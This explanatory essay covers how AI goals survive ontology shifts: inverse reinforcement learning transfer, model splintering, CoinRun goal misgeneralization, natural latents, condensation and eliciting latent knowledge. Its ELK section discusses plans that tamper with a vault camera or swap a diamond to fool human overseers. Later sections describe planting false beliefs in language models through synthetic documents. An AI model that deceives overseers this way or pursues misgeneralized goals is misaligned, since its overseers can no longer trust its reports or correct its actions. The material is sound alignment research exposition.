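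The condition assumes that the program knows exactly how the expert would behave, but in practice it has only a limited number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which this can lead to a large loss. One state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the first expert's world, actions don't affect what happens next, so the expert's behavior fits any reward for the states, including the reverse of the true one. In the second expert's world, a single action has a slight effect. That is enough to meet the exact condition, but if the effect is tiny, the reversed reward still fits the expert's behavior almost perfectly. In a third world, where actions matter a lot, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.8, on a scale where receiving 1 at every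 step is worth 10.

What matters is therefore how different the environments are. For each set of laws, the additions to the reward that nobody could detect form a flat space, like a line or a plane. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle *θ* between these spaces for the two experts, leaving out the constant additions that both spaces contain. If the learned reward fits both experts to within an error *ε̂*, then an agent that uses it under any other laws loses at most an amount proportional to

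*ε̂* / sin²(*θ*/2).

For the two-state world and its swapped version, the angle is about 82 degrees, close to the maximum of 90. If the angle were 1 degree, the bound would be about 5,600 times larger, other things being equal. The idea was also tested in a simulated grid where the experts faced north and east winds. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more and the learned reward transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action had the effect that another had before.

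With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer only to laws close to those the expert faced. The guarantee is weak even with two experts. For rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and a typical amount of randomness in the experts' choices, the bound includes a factor of e<sup>20</sup>, about 485 million. They note that the bound is for the worst case and that better ones may exist.

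Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it also matters which environments the expert works in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes a learner that chooses these environments itself. It first cycles through the available environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then repeatedly picks the one whose demonstrations would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After *n* rounds, the worst loss across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, no matter how many environments there are. In the paper's experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

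All these theorems assume that the states and actions stay the same when the dynamics change. Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows in advance which features of a state the reward could depend on. A boxed AI that discovers quantum mechanics gets new states, and probably new features too.

### One problem or two?

Armstrong has suggested that ontological crises and failures outside the training environment might be the same problem. In both cases, an AI has learned to respond to regular features of its world, and then either discovers that those features were never what it thought or moves to a place that lacks them. It then has to extend what it learned from incomplete data. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places these cases on a continuum. A car painted a new color is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of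 ontology it may be unclear what to do.

A reader objected, giving the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. It learns to go by color, and fails when someone shows it a white cat. The pictures have changed, but the program's model hasn't. The reader thought this distinction mattered for prevention, because designers can guard against unfamiliar pictures by improving the training data or detecting when new data don't resemble it, but to guard against a harmful change of model, they have to alter how the system learns. Armstrong asked whether methods for one problem might also work for the other, and the reader agreed that once something had gone wrong, the responses might be much the same.

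Armstrong seems right that the two problems have the same logical form, because the training data in each fit several extensions of a concept. But people can label a white cat on sight, and they can't do that with the quantum states of the boxed AI.

### How a model splinters

Armstrong's formalism covers both kinds of change. A model *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*} consists of

- a set *F* of features, such as pressure or temperature
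- a set *E* of environments where the model applies, each described by the values of its features
- a probability distribution *Q*, which gives the probability of some facts about the environment when others are known

For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. *Q* is the gas law, and *E* covers the ordinary conditions where the law works. For one mole of gas in a one-litre tank at 300 kelvin, the law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar, whatever the gas is.

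The more accurate van der Waals equation also accounts for how much space the molecules occupy and how strongly they attract each other, both of which vary from gas to gas. It gives a pressure of about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. A mole of gas in that tank, which used to count as one environment, now counts as several because the pressure depends on the gas.

Armstrong calls the new model *M*\* a *refinement* of the old one if it predicts at least as well and covers every old environment. A map *q* connects the two by taking certain new environments back to old ones. Here *q* simply forgets which gas is in the tank. A reward *R* in the old model carries over as a new reward *R*\* if

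*R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*))

for every new environment *e*\* that *q* takes back to an old one. Outside those environments, the formula leaves *R*\* open, and many different rewards may satisfy it. If no single one of them is clearly the natural choice, the refinement *splinters* the reward.

Learning about different gases doesn't splinter the goal of keeping a tank below 30 bar, since both models include pressure. But suppose an AI must keep a room full of gas at normal pressure and temperature, and the gas was always air in training. "Any gas will do" and "only air will do" fit the training equally well, but people would suffocate in a room full of nitrogen. If *q* treats the nitrogen room as an instance of the old "room full of gas", then under the formula the AI must accept any gas. If *q* covers only rooms full of air, the formula doesn't settle whether other gases are acceptable.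 Choosing *q* therefore partly determines the goal, as does choosing de Blanc's translation map.

The definition also depends on what counts as natural or simple, which Armstrong admits is loosely defined. In the quantum box example, allowing a tolerance and maximizing *P*(*B*) are both simple extensions of the classical goal, and the formalism doesn't rank them.

Another of Armstrong's examples is a robot that learns to pick out red cubes from a pile of red cubes and blue eggs. The cubes are also smooth and dark, while the eggs are furry and glow. The robot might learn to give 1 point for being a cube, ½ for being smooth, ½ for being dark and −1 for being red. A red cube then scores 1 and a blue egg 0, as the trainers intended, even though the robot penalizes red. If the robot later sees a smooth, dark, blue cube, it will give the cube 2 points. But if it sees only that an object is red,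 it can infer that the object is probably a smooth, dark cube and still score it correctly.

The order of changes also matters. Suppose the robot can see only color at first. It moves to a factory where objects come in every combination of color and shape, and keeps picking out red ones. If it then learns to see shapes, it already has a clear goal of picking out red things and no reason to reconsider. But if it reviews its original training, it will find that "red" and "cube" explained the examples equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends that an AI compare each new model with a model of its training environment rather than with the latest version of its goal. Otherwise, an AI that goes through several ontology shifts could settle a question that its trainers never answered.

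### Generating several extensions

Armstrong proposes *concept extrapolation* as a response. When a concept splinters, the AI generates several extensions of it that fit its training. It can then choose one, act cautiously with all of them in mind, or ask a person.

In the interview, he describes a test with pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad", with the word also written on each picture. An AI that gains the ability to change the text can produce unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. Its training fits two goals, one about faces and one about words, and the test requires the AI to generate both goals.

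The number of candidates depends on which features vary separately. In another test, each picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the pictures. If the AI then sees unlabeled pictures with a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately. If it sees pictures that mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should consider different features. The AI has to see such pictures to learn this, even though they don't need labels. A boxed AI could work out from theory that unusual quantum states are possible, but it would probably have no observations of a computer in one.

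Armstrong describes asking people to choose the right extension of a goal as a practical stopgap for present systems. He expects it to fail for AIs much more intelligent than people. He also thinks it is harder to get the right extension onto the list of candidates than to choose it from the list, so most of the problem would already be solved if an AI were hesitating between making people happy and making videos of happy people.

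Armstrong mentions adding the logarithms of the candidate goals' scores as a way to act cautiously. Suppose one plan scores 100 for happy people and 1 for happy videos, while another scores 50 for each. Simple addition favors the first plan, by 101 to 100. Adding natural logarithms favors the second, by about 7.8 to 4.6, because it does reasonably well on both goals. This method makes sense if resources can be shared between the goals, but Armstrong concedes that it doesn't work if the goals are opposed.

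The method can also fail if even one candidate is impossible to satisfy. Suppose one of the boxed AI's candidates requires *P*(*B*) to be exactly 1. Every lasting plan scores 0 on that candidate, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so all plans end up equally bad. Someone has to remove such candidates first, which requires knowing which readings are unreasonable.

### Is there a single correct extension?

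Some concepts have one obvious successor after a change of theory, but Armstrong thinks others have more than one, or none. He argues that the everyday concept of temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He sees no real successors to the ancient Greek elements. He also warns that physics may make extrapolation look easier than it is, because the underlying laws turned out to be simple and the older theories were approximations to them. Human values might have no such simple core. Still, he takes the spread of legal equality, from a declaration about "all men" to votes for women, as evidence that people can extend a moral concept successfully.

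Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, pressed him on how an AI would rule out absurd extensions. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so the world is always in a state that no training example covered. The evidence so far fits both "Filan wants a high bank balance" and "Filan wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards". If the AI gives both extensions equal weight, they cancel out and it stops caring about the balance.

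Armstrong answered that people don't worry about such possibilities when they predict the weather or the movements of atoms, and that an AI could treat values the same way. It could favor simple extensions and take into account that hardly anyone wants their preferences to reverse for no reason. A strong enough preference for simplicity solves Filan's example, because the reversed extension takes longer to describe and so gets little weight. But the result then depends on the AI's prior, as it did with the rival concepts of the box. Someone still has to choose a prior that treats the length of the blockchain as irrelevant and the presence of oxygen as important.

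The reward signal poses the opposite problem, because it always fits the training data perfectly. Armstrong hopes for a formula that identifies goals of this kind by their structure, for instance because the AI could satisfy them by controlling only a small part of the universe. He put the chance such a formula exists at about 40%. He believes the next-best explanation of the data, after the reward signal, would often be close to what the trainers meant, but says he hasn't proved it. He also says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, and that the question is mainly one for experiments.

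### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known experiments use CoinRun, a simple video game where an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and reaching it brought the only reward (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin, the agents avoided enemies as skillfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

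Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent stays competent in the new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behavior in every training level.

An agent's behavior may not fit a single concept. The agents had two parts, an *actor* that chose movements and a *critic* that estimated the value of each situation. The critic gave its highest values to situations next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor kept going through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. "Go right" describes the actor's goal, but "be at the wall" better describes what the critic valued.

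In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so color mattered more to them than shape, although the training had given them no reason to prefer either. Other agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect keys they couldn't use.

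More varied training helps a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But this worked because the trainers knew that the coin's position was the misleading feature.

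*CoinRun* (2023) tries to solve the problem without new rewards by using concept extrapolation. When the coin was moved, an ordinary agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference might come only from the ordinary agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and it ran straight past coins that lay off its path. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. According to the paper, it learned to go for the coin. It had the advantage of seeing the coin and the end of the level in different places, just as the unlabeled pictures showed which digits could vary separately.

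Making models larger hasn't removed the ambiguity. The language models in the inoculation experiments of 2025 and 2026 are far larger than the networks in these games, but they also learned misleading features and conditions that their trainers hadn't intended.

### New levels and new ontologies

Langosco and colleagues did not let their agents learn during the test levels. The network processed the same kind of picture in the same way as before, so its ontology didn't change. Failure in such a test still shows that the agent never had the intended goal, and a better theory of the world is unlikely to supply it by accident. Success is weaker evidence, because an agent that finds coins anywhere has learned to ignore position, but its trainers don't know what it would do if its model of the game changed so that no one concept corresponded to "coin".

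Testing that directly would require changing the agent's world model, not just its surroundings. Experimenters could train an agent on one representation of the game, replace that representation with a more accurate one that divides coins into parts, and see what the agent does when the parts separate. They would also have to decide in advance which behavior counts as success, since neither the game nor the old reward determines whether half a coin is worth anything.

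The two-state world shows that a goal can transfer to new laws and still be ambiguous when the agent revises its model of the world. Suppose an agent has learned the correct reward, 1 for each step in *G*, and goes to *G* both before and after the swap. It then discovers that *G* is really two permanent states, *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>, and that every trip to *G* had ended in one or the other with equal probability. A reward of 1 per step in each state fits all the old behavior, but so does a reward of 2 per step in *G*<sub>1</sub> and 0 in *G*<sub>2</sub>, because the trip is worth 9 on average either way.

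If the agent finds a way to choose between the two states, it matters which reward is right. Under the first reward, each state is worth 9 from the start. Under the second, *G*<sub>1</sub> is worth 18 and *G*<sub>2</sub> is worth nothing. Swapping the actions again would not help the trainers tell which reward is right, because every trip would still be equally likely to end in either state. They would need an environment that leads to *G*<sub>1</sub> more often than to *G*<sub>2</sub>. They would also need an expert who knows about both states and cares about the difference, because an expert without that knowledge can't show a preference between them.

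## Whether a better model still contains the old concept

An agent that divides *G* into *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> can still tell when it is in *G*, because being in either new state means being in *G*. Its new model contains the old concept, even if the agent doesn't yet know how to value the two halves. After a deeper change, the new model might contain nothing that matches the old concept, or it might contain a match that neither the agent nor its designers can find. Some theorems establish when a model must contain a given concept, but proving that the concept is in the model doesn't show where it is.

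### Concepts that a new model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but explain them with different *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses but that nobody observes directly. For an ontology shift, the two agents can be one AI before and after it changes its model. They call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

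- *Mediation*: it makes the two parts independent, so that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub> by looking at *X*<sub>1</sub>.
- *Redundancy*: its value can be read off *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, and also off *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a sealed tank. A thermometer gives the same reading in any two well-separated chunks of the gas. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about the movements of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

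The central theorem is that if *R* can be read off either part, and *M* makes the parts independent, then *R* is a function of *M*. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose *R* = *f*(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *g*(*X*<sub>2</sub>), and fix any value *m* of *M*. Given *m*, the two parts are independent, so *f*(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *g*(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too. For any value *r*,

*P*(*R* = *r* | *m*) = *P*(*f*(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *r* | *m*) × *P*(*g*(*X*<sub>2</sub>) = *r* | *m*) = *P*(*R* = *r* | *m*)².

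Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Each value of *M* therefore leaves just one possible value of *R*.

Let *R* be a concept from the old model and *M* be whatever the new model uses to explain why the two parts are related. Anyone who knows *M* can work out *R*, however unfamiliar the new model looks. The proof requires only that *R* can be worked out from each part alone, not that *R* makes the parts independent.

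No weaker condition would guarantee this. The new model might use *X*<sub>1</sub> as its latent variable, since someone who knows *X*<sub>1</sub> learns nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub> by looking at *X*<sub>1</sub> again. For the guarantee to hold in that case, the old concept must be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>, and by the same argument, of *X*<sub>2</sub>. The guarantee also implies that two natural latents for the same parts are functions of each other, so they carry the same information in different forms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do.

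Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and splits the flips in half. Given the bias, the halves are independent. If the coin is roughly fair, each half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. The two estimates will usually agree to the nearest tenth but rarely to the nearest thousandth, so only a rounded version of the bias is nearly natural.

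Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors by *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If one part leaves at most *ε*<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about *R*, and *M* falls short of making the parts independent by *ε*<sub>med</sub> bits, then someone who knows *M* is uncertain about *R* by at most

*ε*<sub>med</sub> + 2*ε*<sub>red</sub>.

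They calculate this for two batches of 1,000 flips each, where *R* is whether the first batch had more heads than tails. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about *R*, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair, for which the two batches can easily have different majorities.

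### Temperature, diamonds and the box

The guarantee holds only if the old and new models make the same predictions about the two parts, both models divide the world into those parts in the same way, and the new model explains everything the parts have in common.

The old and new models have to make the same predictions only about the two chosen parts, so a new physical theory can meet this condition even if it differs from the old one elsewhere. Newton's and Einstein's theories agree almost perfectly about slow bodies, so a concept that can be worked out from either of two slow bodies alone should survive the change of theory for such bodies. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their work will carry over to theories that nobody has thought of yet. In this example, the check would not show whether the concept also survives for fast bodies, such as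 fast spacecraft.

The case that a better model still contains the old concept is strongest for temperature. De Blanc's agent has the goal of keeping a region at a set temperature, and its quantum model may have no atoms in it. If that model predicts the same thermometer readings as the old one and explains why readings from different parts of the region match, it still contains temperature in some form. The argument fails if someone heats one end of the region, because the parts then have different temperatures and measuring one no longer reveals the other.

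"This stone is diamond" also does well, since anyone can test a piece from either end of the stone. But the diamond maximizer wants to increase the total amount of diamond in the universe, and nobody can work out that total from either of two separate parts. Another limit is that an agent can ignore a concept its model still contains, as the atomic diamond maximizer does because its utility function counts something else. The giant imaginary computer in its model has to account for why the two ends of a stone look alike, so "diamond" is still a function of what is in the computer's memory.

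For the box, the two parts could be the recordings of two devices that detect whether the AI is inside. Suppose each device is wrong one time in ten, independently of the other, and the AI is inside half the time. One device then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem guarantees only that the new model leaves no more than 0.94. This is a very weak guarantee, because the maximum is 1. If each part instead contains the recordings of eleven such devices, a majority vote within a part is wrong about three times in 10,000. Each part then leaves less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty, and the new model leaves less than 0.008.

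A concept is therefore more likely to survive if it leaves many independent traces. This favors the concept the trainers wanted, the position of the hardware, over one of its rivals, "the floor sensor reads 'inside'". The hardware's position affects both groups of devices, but a floor sensor stuck at "inside" affects only its own group. The sensor's reading can't be inferred from the other group, so a new model is less likely to contain that concept.

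The two parts can also be two moments in time. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in systems where one feature stays the same while the rest get scrambled. For example, an AI that rolls around in a closed box for an hour could end up anywhere in it, but it will still be inside. Whether the AI is inside therefore connects the two moments, unlike its exact position. This no longer holds if the door is open, because the AI could roll out.

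None of this determines which quantum reading of "inside" to use, because the theorem is about averages over what both models expect to happen. Suppose strange quantum states have a total probability of one in a million. A version of "inside" that gave the opposite answer in all of them would differ from the old concept by about 0.00002 bits, so both versions easily pass. The difference is negligible for an AI that only predicts, but an AI that looks for extreme ways to satisfy its goal may steer into the strange states, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

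### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model has many concepts that build on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation*, by imagining an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. Each notebook behind the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with a question they ask. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

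Suppose the answers to two questions take up 40 pages each, and 30 of those pages are the same.

| Arrangement | Pages for the first question | Pages for the second question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each question | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| One notebook for everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A shared notebook and a short one for each question | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others in every column. In Demski's example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics share a notebook on differential equations. Ordinary compression minimizes total length and ignores how people use the text, so it would favor one dense notebook. The probabilistic version of the theory replaces notebooks with latent variables and pages with entropy.

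Eisenstat proved that two systems of latent variables that both come close to the minimum for every set of questions must approximately correspond to each other. *A summary of condensation*, a March 2026 comparison of the two theories, derives the agreement between natural latents as a special case with one shared notebook. If both systems are perfect, each concept, taken together with the more general ones it depends on, can be worked out from its counterpart. If they are only nearly perfect, some of the information may be in neighboring concepts, and recovering it requires a few of those as well. An AI that looked for a single term meaning "inside the box" could then miss a concept that its new model has spread over several terms.

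Good condensations exist when a few observations are enough to estimate the variables behind them. *A summary of condensation* gives the example of 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters. Each point shows roughly where the center of its cluster is, so the centers make good concepts.

Demski points out that a near-perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. For example, suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and a third is on only when exactly one of the first two is on. Any two lamps are unrelated, which favors giving each lamp its own 1-bit notebook. But someone who asks about all three then has to fetch 3 bits when 2 would be enough. No arrangement is best for every visitor, so two sensible librarians could organize the same facts differently.

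Demski also has reservations about the theory because it ignores how much computation is needed, and because its rules about tags and multiple questions are hard to justify except by the results they make possible. *Research directions in condensation* describes current work on almost perfect condensations and on a version of the theory that measures information by program length.

The list of questions matters most for a goal. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski describes the benefit of condensation as being able to answer typical questions from a small part of the information. "Am I in the box?" gets its own short notebook only if it is a typical question. If an AI adopted new physics and then worked on problems where the box made no difference, it might organize its knowledge so that the answer was still there but took a lot of work to extract.

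### Translating the model or predicting the human

If the model contains the concept, the theorem about natural latents implies that the concept is a function of the model's variables, but it doesn't limit how complicated that function can be. For example, the theorem would still hold if a model stored the temperature in encrypted form.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get at such knowledge. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People look at the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond seems safe. But a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not predict the misleading video accurately.

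The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- A *direct translator* works out where the diamond is from the predictor's own variables. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond and whether they are on the pedestal.
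- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude.

The two reporters give different answers when the video would fool a person, but no training case covers that, because people can't correctly label cases that fool them. If the trainers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, since it reproduces the mistake. A reporter for the boxed AI would have the same ambiguity, since it might say where the hardware is or where the overseers would say it is.

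Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case. They imagine a builder who proposes methods and a breaker who looks for a situation where each would fail. The builder might first use AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that training a network may discover facts with less computation than anything resembling science would need. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed humans available and still miss facts that only the predictor has learned.

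People might adopt the predictor's own model and use it to label the cases. But if the best model has no variables for "diamond" or "robber", the people undergo an ontology shift instead of the AI, and they won't know how to answer questions about diamonds or robbers when they reason with that model.

The builder can also try to make training favor the translator by penalizing complexity. This might rule out the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only needs definitions of the human concepts. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size. Suppose the simulator takes a million lines of code, and the translator needs another 100,000 for each layer between everyday objects and the predictor's physics (solid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields and so on). After ten layers, the translator is no longer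 smaller than the simulator.

A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it fails if the human's reasoning takes little computation to imitate, or if the translator has to combine values from a large share of, say, 10<sup>13</sup> variables. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later held a competition for new ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The simulator normally ignores most of that state, but it could still earn the reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video.

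These counterexamples rule out guarantees, but they don't show which reporter ordinary training would produce. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a network to answer. They also doubt that the most likely mismatch is a clean break in physics, such as the discovery that everything consists of vibrating strings. They worry more about a model that works in a messy way that people wouldn't recognize as using concepts at all. Such a model is a harder case than the boxed AI, because the boxed AI's new physics is already explained in textbooks.

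### Whose ontology should state the values?

An AI that learns what people want by watching them has to express their wishes in either their ontology or its own. Inverse reinforcement learning normally doesn't distinguish between the two, so it assumes that people plan with the AI's model of the world. This assumption fails when people act on false beliefs. For example, someone might keep a radium clock by the bed before anybody knows that radium is harmful. An AI that assumes the owner understands radiation must conclude that the owner either likes radiation or made a mistake. To explain the mistake, the AI needs to know what the owner believed about clocks, which requires a model of the owner's ontology.

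If the AI states the values in human terms, it could choose the plan that looks best according to people's model of the world. This uses the AI's skill at finding plans, but not its better predictions. If a plan relied on molecular machines that people's model didn't cover, that model might predict that the plan would do nothing.

The AI could instead translate the human utility function into its own model, with something like de Blanc's map. The translation then has to be right for nearly every course of events the AI could bring about, because the AI searches them for the one with the highest score. If the map scores one disaster in a billion as a triumph, a thorough search will probably find it. Some human concepts may also be much harder to translate than "diamond". People want to keep their autonomy, for instance, but an AI might predict the world well without a variable for autonomy.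 There would then be no reason to expect the concept to be a natural latent.

### Can the search be fully automatic?

Some researchers suspect that no automatic method could reliably find human concepts in a model by using only a narrow set of examples. Suppose a method takes cases that people find easy to label and produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the right answer is "no", and that correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set. People can add that case to the easy set and run the method again, perhaps with a new predictor. If this always works until no cases are left, the final reporter answers every question correctly, including questions about situations far beyond human understanding.

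That seems too good to be true, because extending a concept to a strange situation partly depends on what people value. If surgery turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, the dog would look healthy, but it would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth. If a diamond were mirrored the same way, nobody would mind. To tell that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" and not for "diamond in the vault", the reporter would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. Yet the training examples were all plain factual questions, so either the information about values came from nowhere or the method can't exist.

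One reply is that the reporter doesn't need an answer for every case. It could output "unclear" when a diamond has been taken apart and put back together, and a planner could consider only plans where the diamond is clearly safe. The proponents answer that the reporter would still need a way to determine when to stop extending a concept, which also requires knowledge of human values. For example, someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would have thought the mirrored dog was a clear case.

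Another reply is that the argument shifts from questions with objective answers to questions whose meaning depends on what people want. If it includes the second kind, its assumption that the method always finds another correct "yes" was doubtful from the start, so its strange conclusion is unsurprising.

This reply seems right, and the proponents themselves say they found no formal contradiction and have not shown that the repeated process would ever finish. But the argument does show a limit of methods for finding concepts. The trainers might use such a method to learn whether the AI's hardware is behind the wall, a fact they merely can't see. Whether a quantum state with *P*(*B*) = 0.95 should count as inside is a question they can't settle this way, unless the method's data includes some evidence of why they wanted a box.

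### What trained networks contain

Neural networks offer some evidence on whether different learners arrive at the same concepts. A network represents each input, such as a picture or a sentence, as a long list of numbers, and researchers can check whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data drive this convergence. On this view, pictures and text both reflect the same underlying world. If that is right, a more capable successor to the boxed AI should have many of its predecessor's concepts.

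Later researchers have translated between the representations of different networks using only their internal geometry, without examples of matching inputs, according to *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026). The paper examines whether the same can be done with recordings of human brains. For example, if three concepts in one network lie at distances 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and three in another network do too, there is only one way to match them. If all the distances are equal, six matchings fit equally well, just as de Blanc's method can't distinguish two identical rooms. Such a method might find an old concept in a new model without labels, provided that the concept had a distinctive place among its neighbors.

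Critics accept much of the similarity between models but dispute what it means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to the underlying reality in the 2024 proposal, because that reality is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, and that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations. The weaker claim might be enough for an AI's goal to survive, because old and new models can share the concept "inside the box" even if it doesn't match the deepest level of reality. Chance correlations would be a more serious problem, since a translation that relied on them could fail as soon as the AI did something new.

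A network can also predict very well without the concept we would expect it to use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested a network that had learned to predict the paths of planets. Newton explained such paths by a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The experimenters trained the network on a few more examples to output the force on the planet at each point. If it had already organized its knowledge around forces, it should have generalized correctly from these examples. Instead, its outputs followed a law that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the earlier study found no sign of gravitational forces inside a network about the size of GPT-2, even after training on up to 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such networks divide their data.

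This doesn't contradict the theorem about natural latents. A planet's acceleration can be calculated from its path, so a network that predicts the path must contain the information needed to find the acceleration. But the network did not hold that information in a form that a little training could bring out. Suppose an AI with such a network had to keep the gravitational pull on a probe below some limit, and learned what "pull" meant from a few examples. It could steer the probe expertly and still break the limit, because it would generalize from those examples using an incorrect law of gravity.

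The orbit network had no goal, but an experimenter could change the beliefs of a language model that has one by training it on artificial documents, as Jose and Stastny did. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of such documents affect how strongly a model believes a false statement they present as true. The experiment started with poor documents that contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and were inconsistent in places with the invented background they were meant to support. The language model Claude then revised them. The false belief became much stronger when the documents agreed with that background and stated the false statement directly. Making them more realistic had far less effect, and the credibility of the people and institutions they cited hardly mattered.

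Beliefs acquired this way are firmer than those a model takes from its instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained on about 200 to 500 documents per fact to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. For comparison, 25 other models each learned a single false fact from 10,000 documents. The first model believed the listed facts more firmly than an ordinary model given them in its prompt, but it gave them up more easily than the other 25 did theirs when someone argued with it over several turns.

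An experimenter could train a model to protect a familiar kind of thing, then use such documents to teach it that this kind is really two kinds. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that adding a new distinction would be easier than overriding an old belief. If the model went on protecting both kinds equally, the experimenter couldn't yet conclude that its goal had survived, because the model might have learned to repeat the new theory without using it to decide what to do. To rule that out, the experimenter would also need tasks unrelated to the goal that the model could solve only by relying on the distinction.
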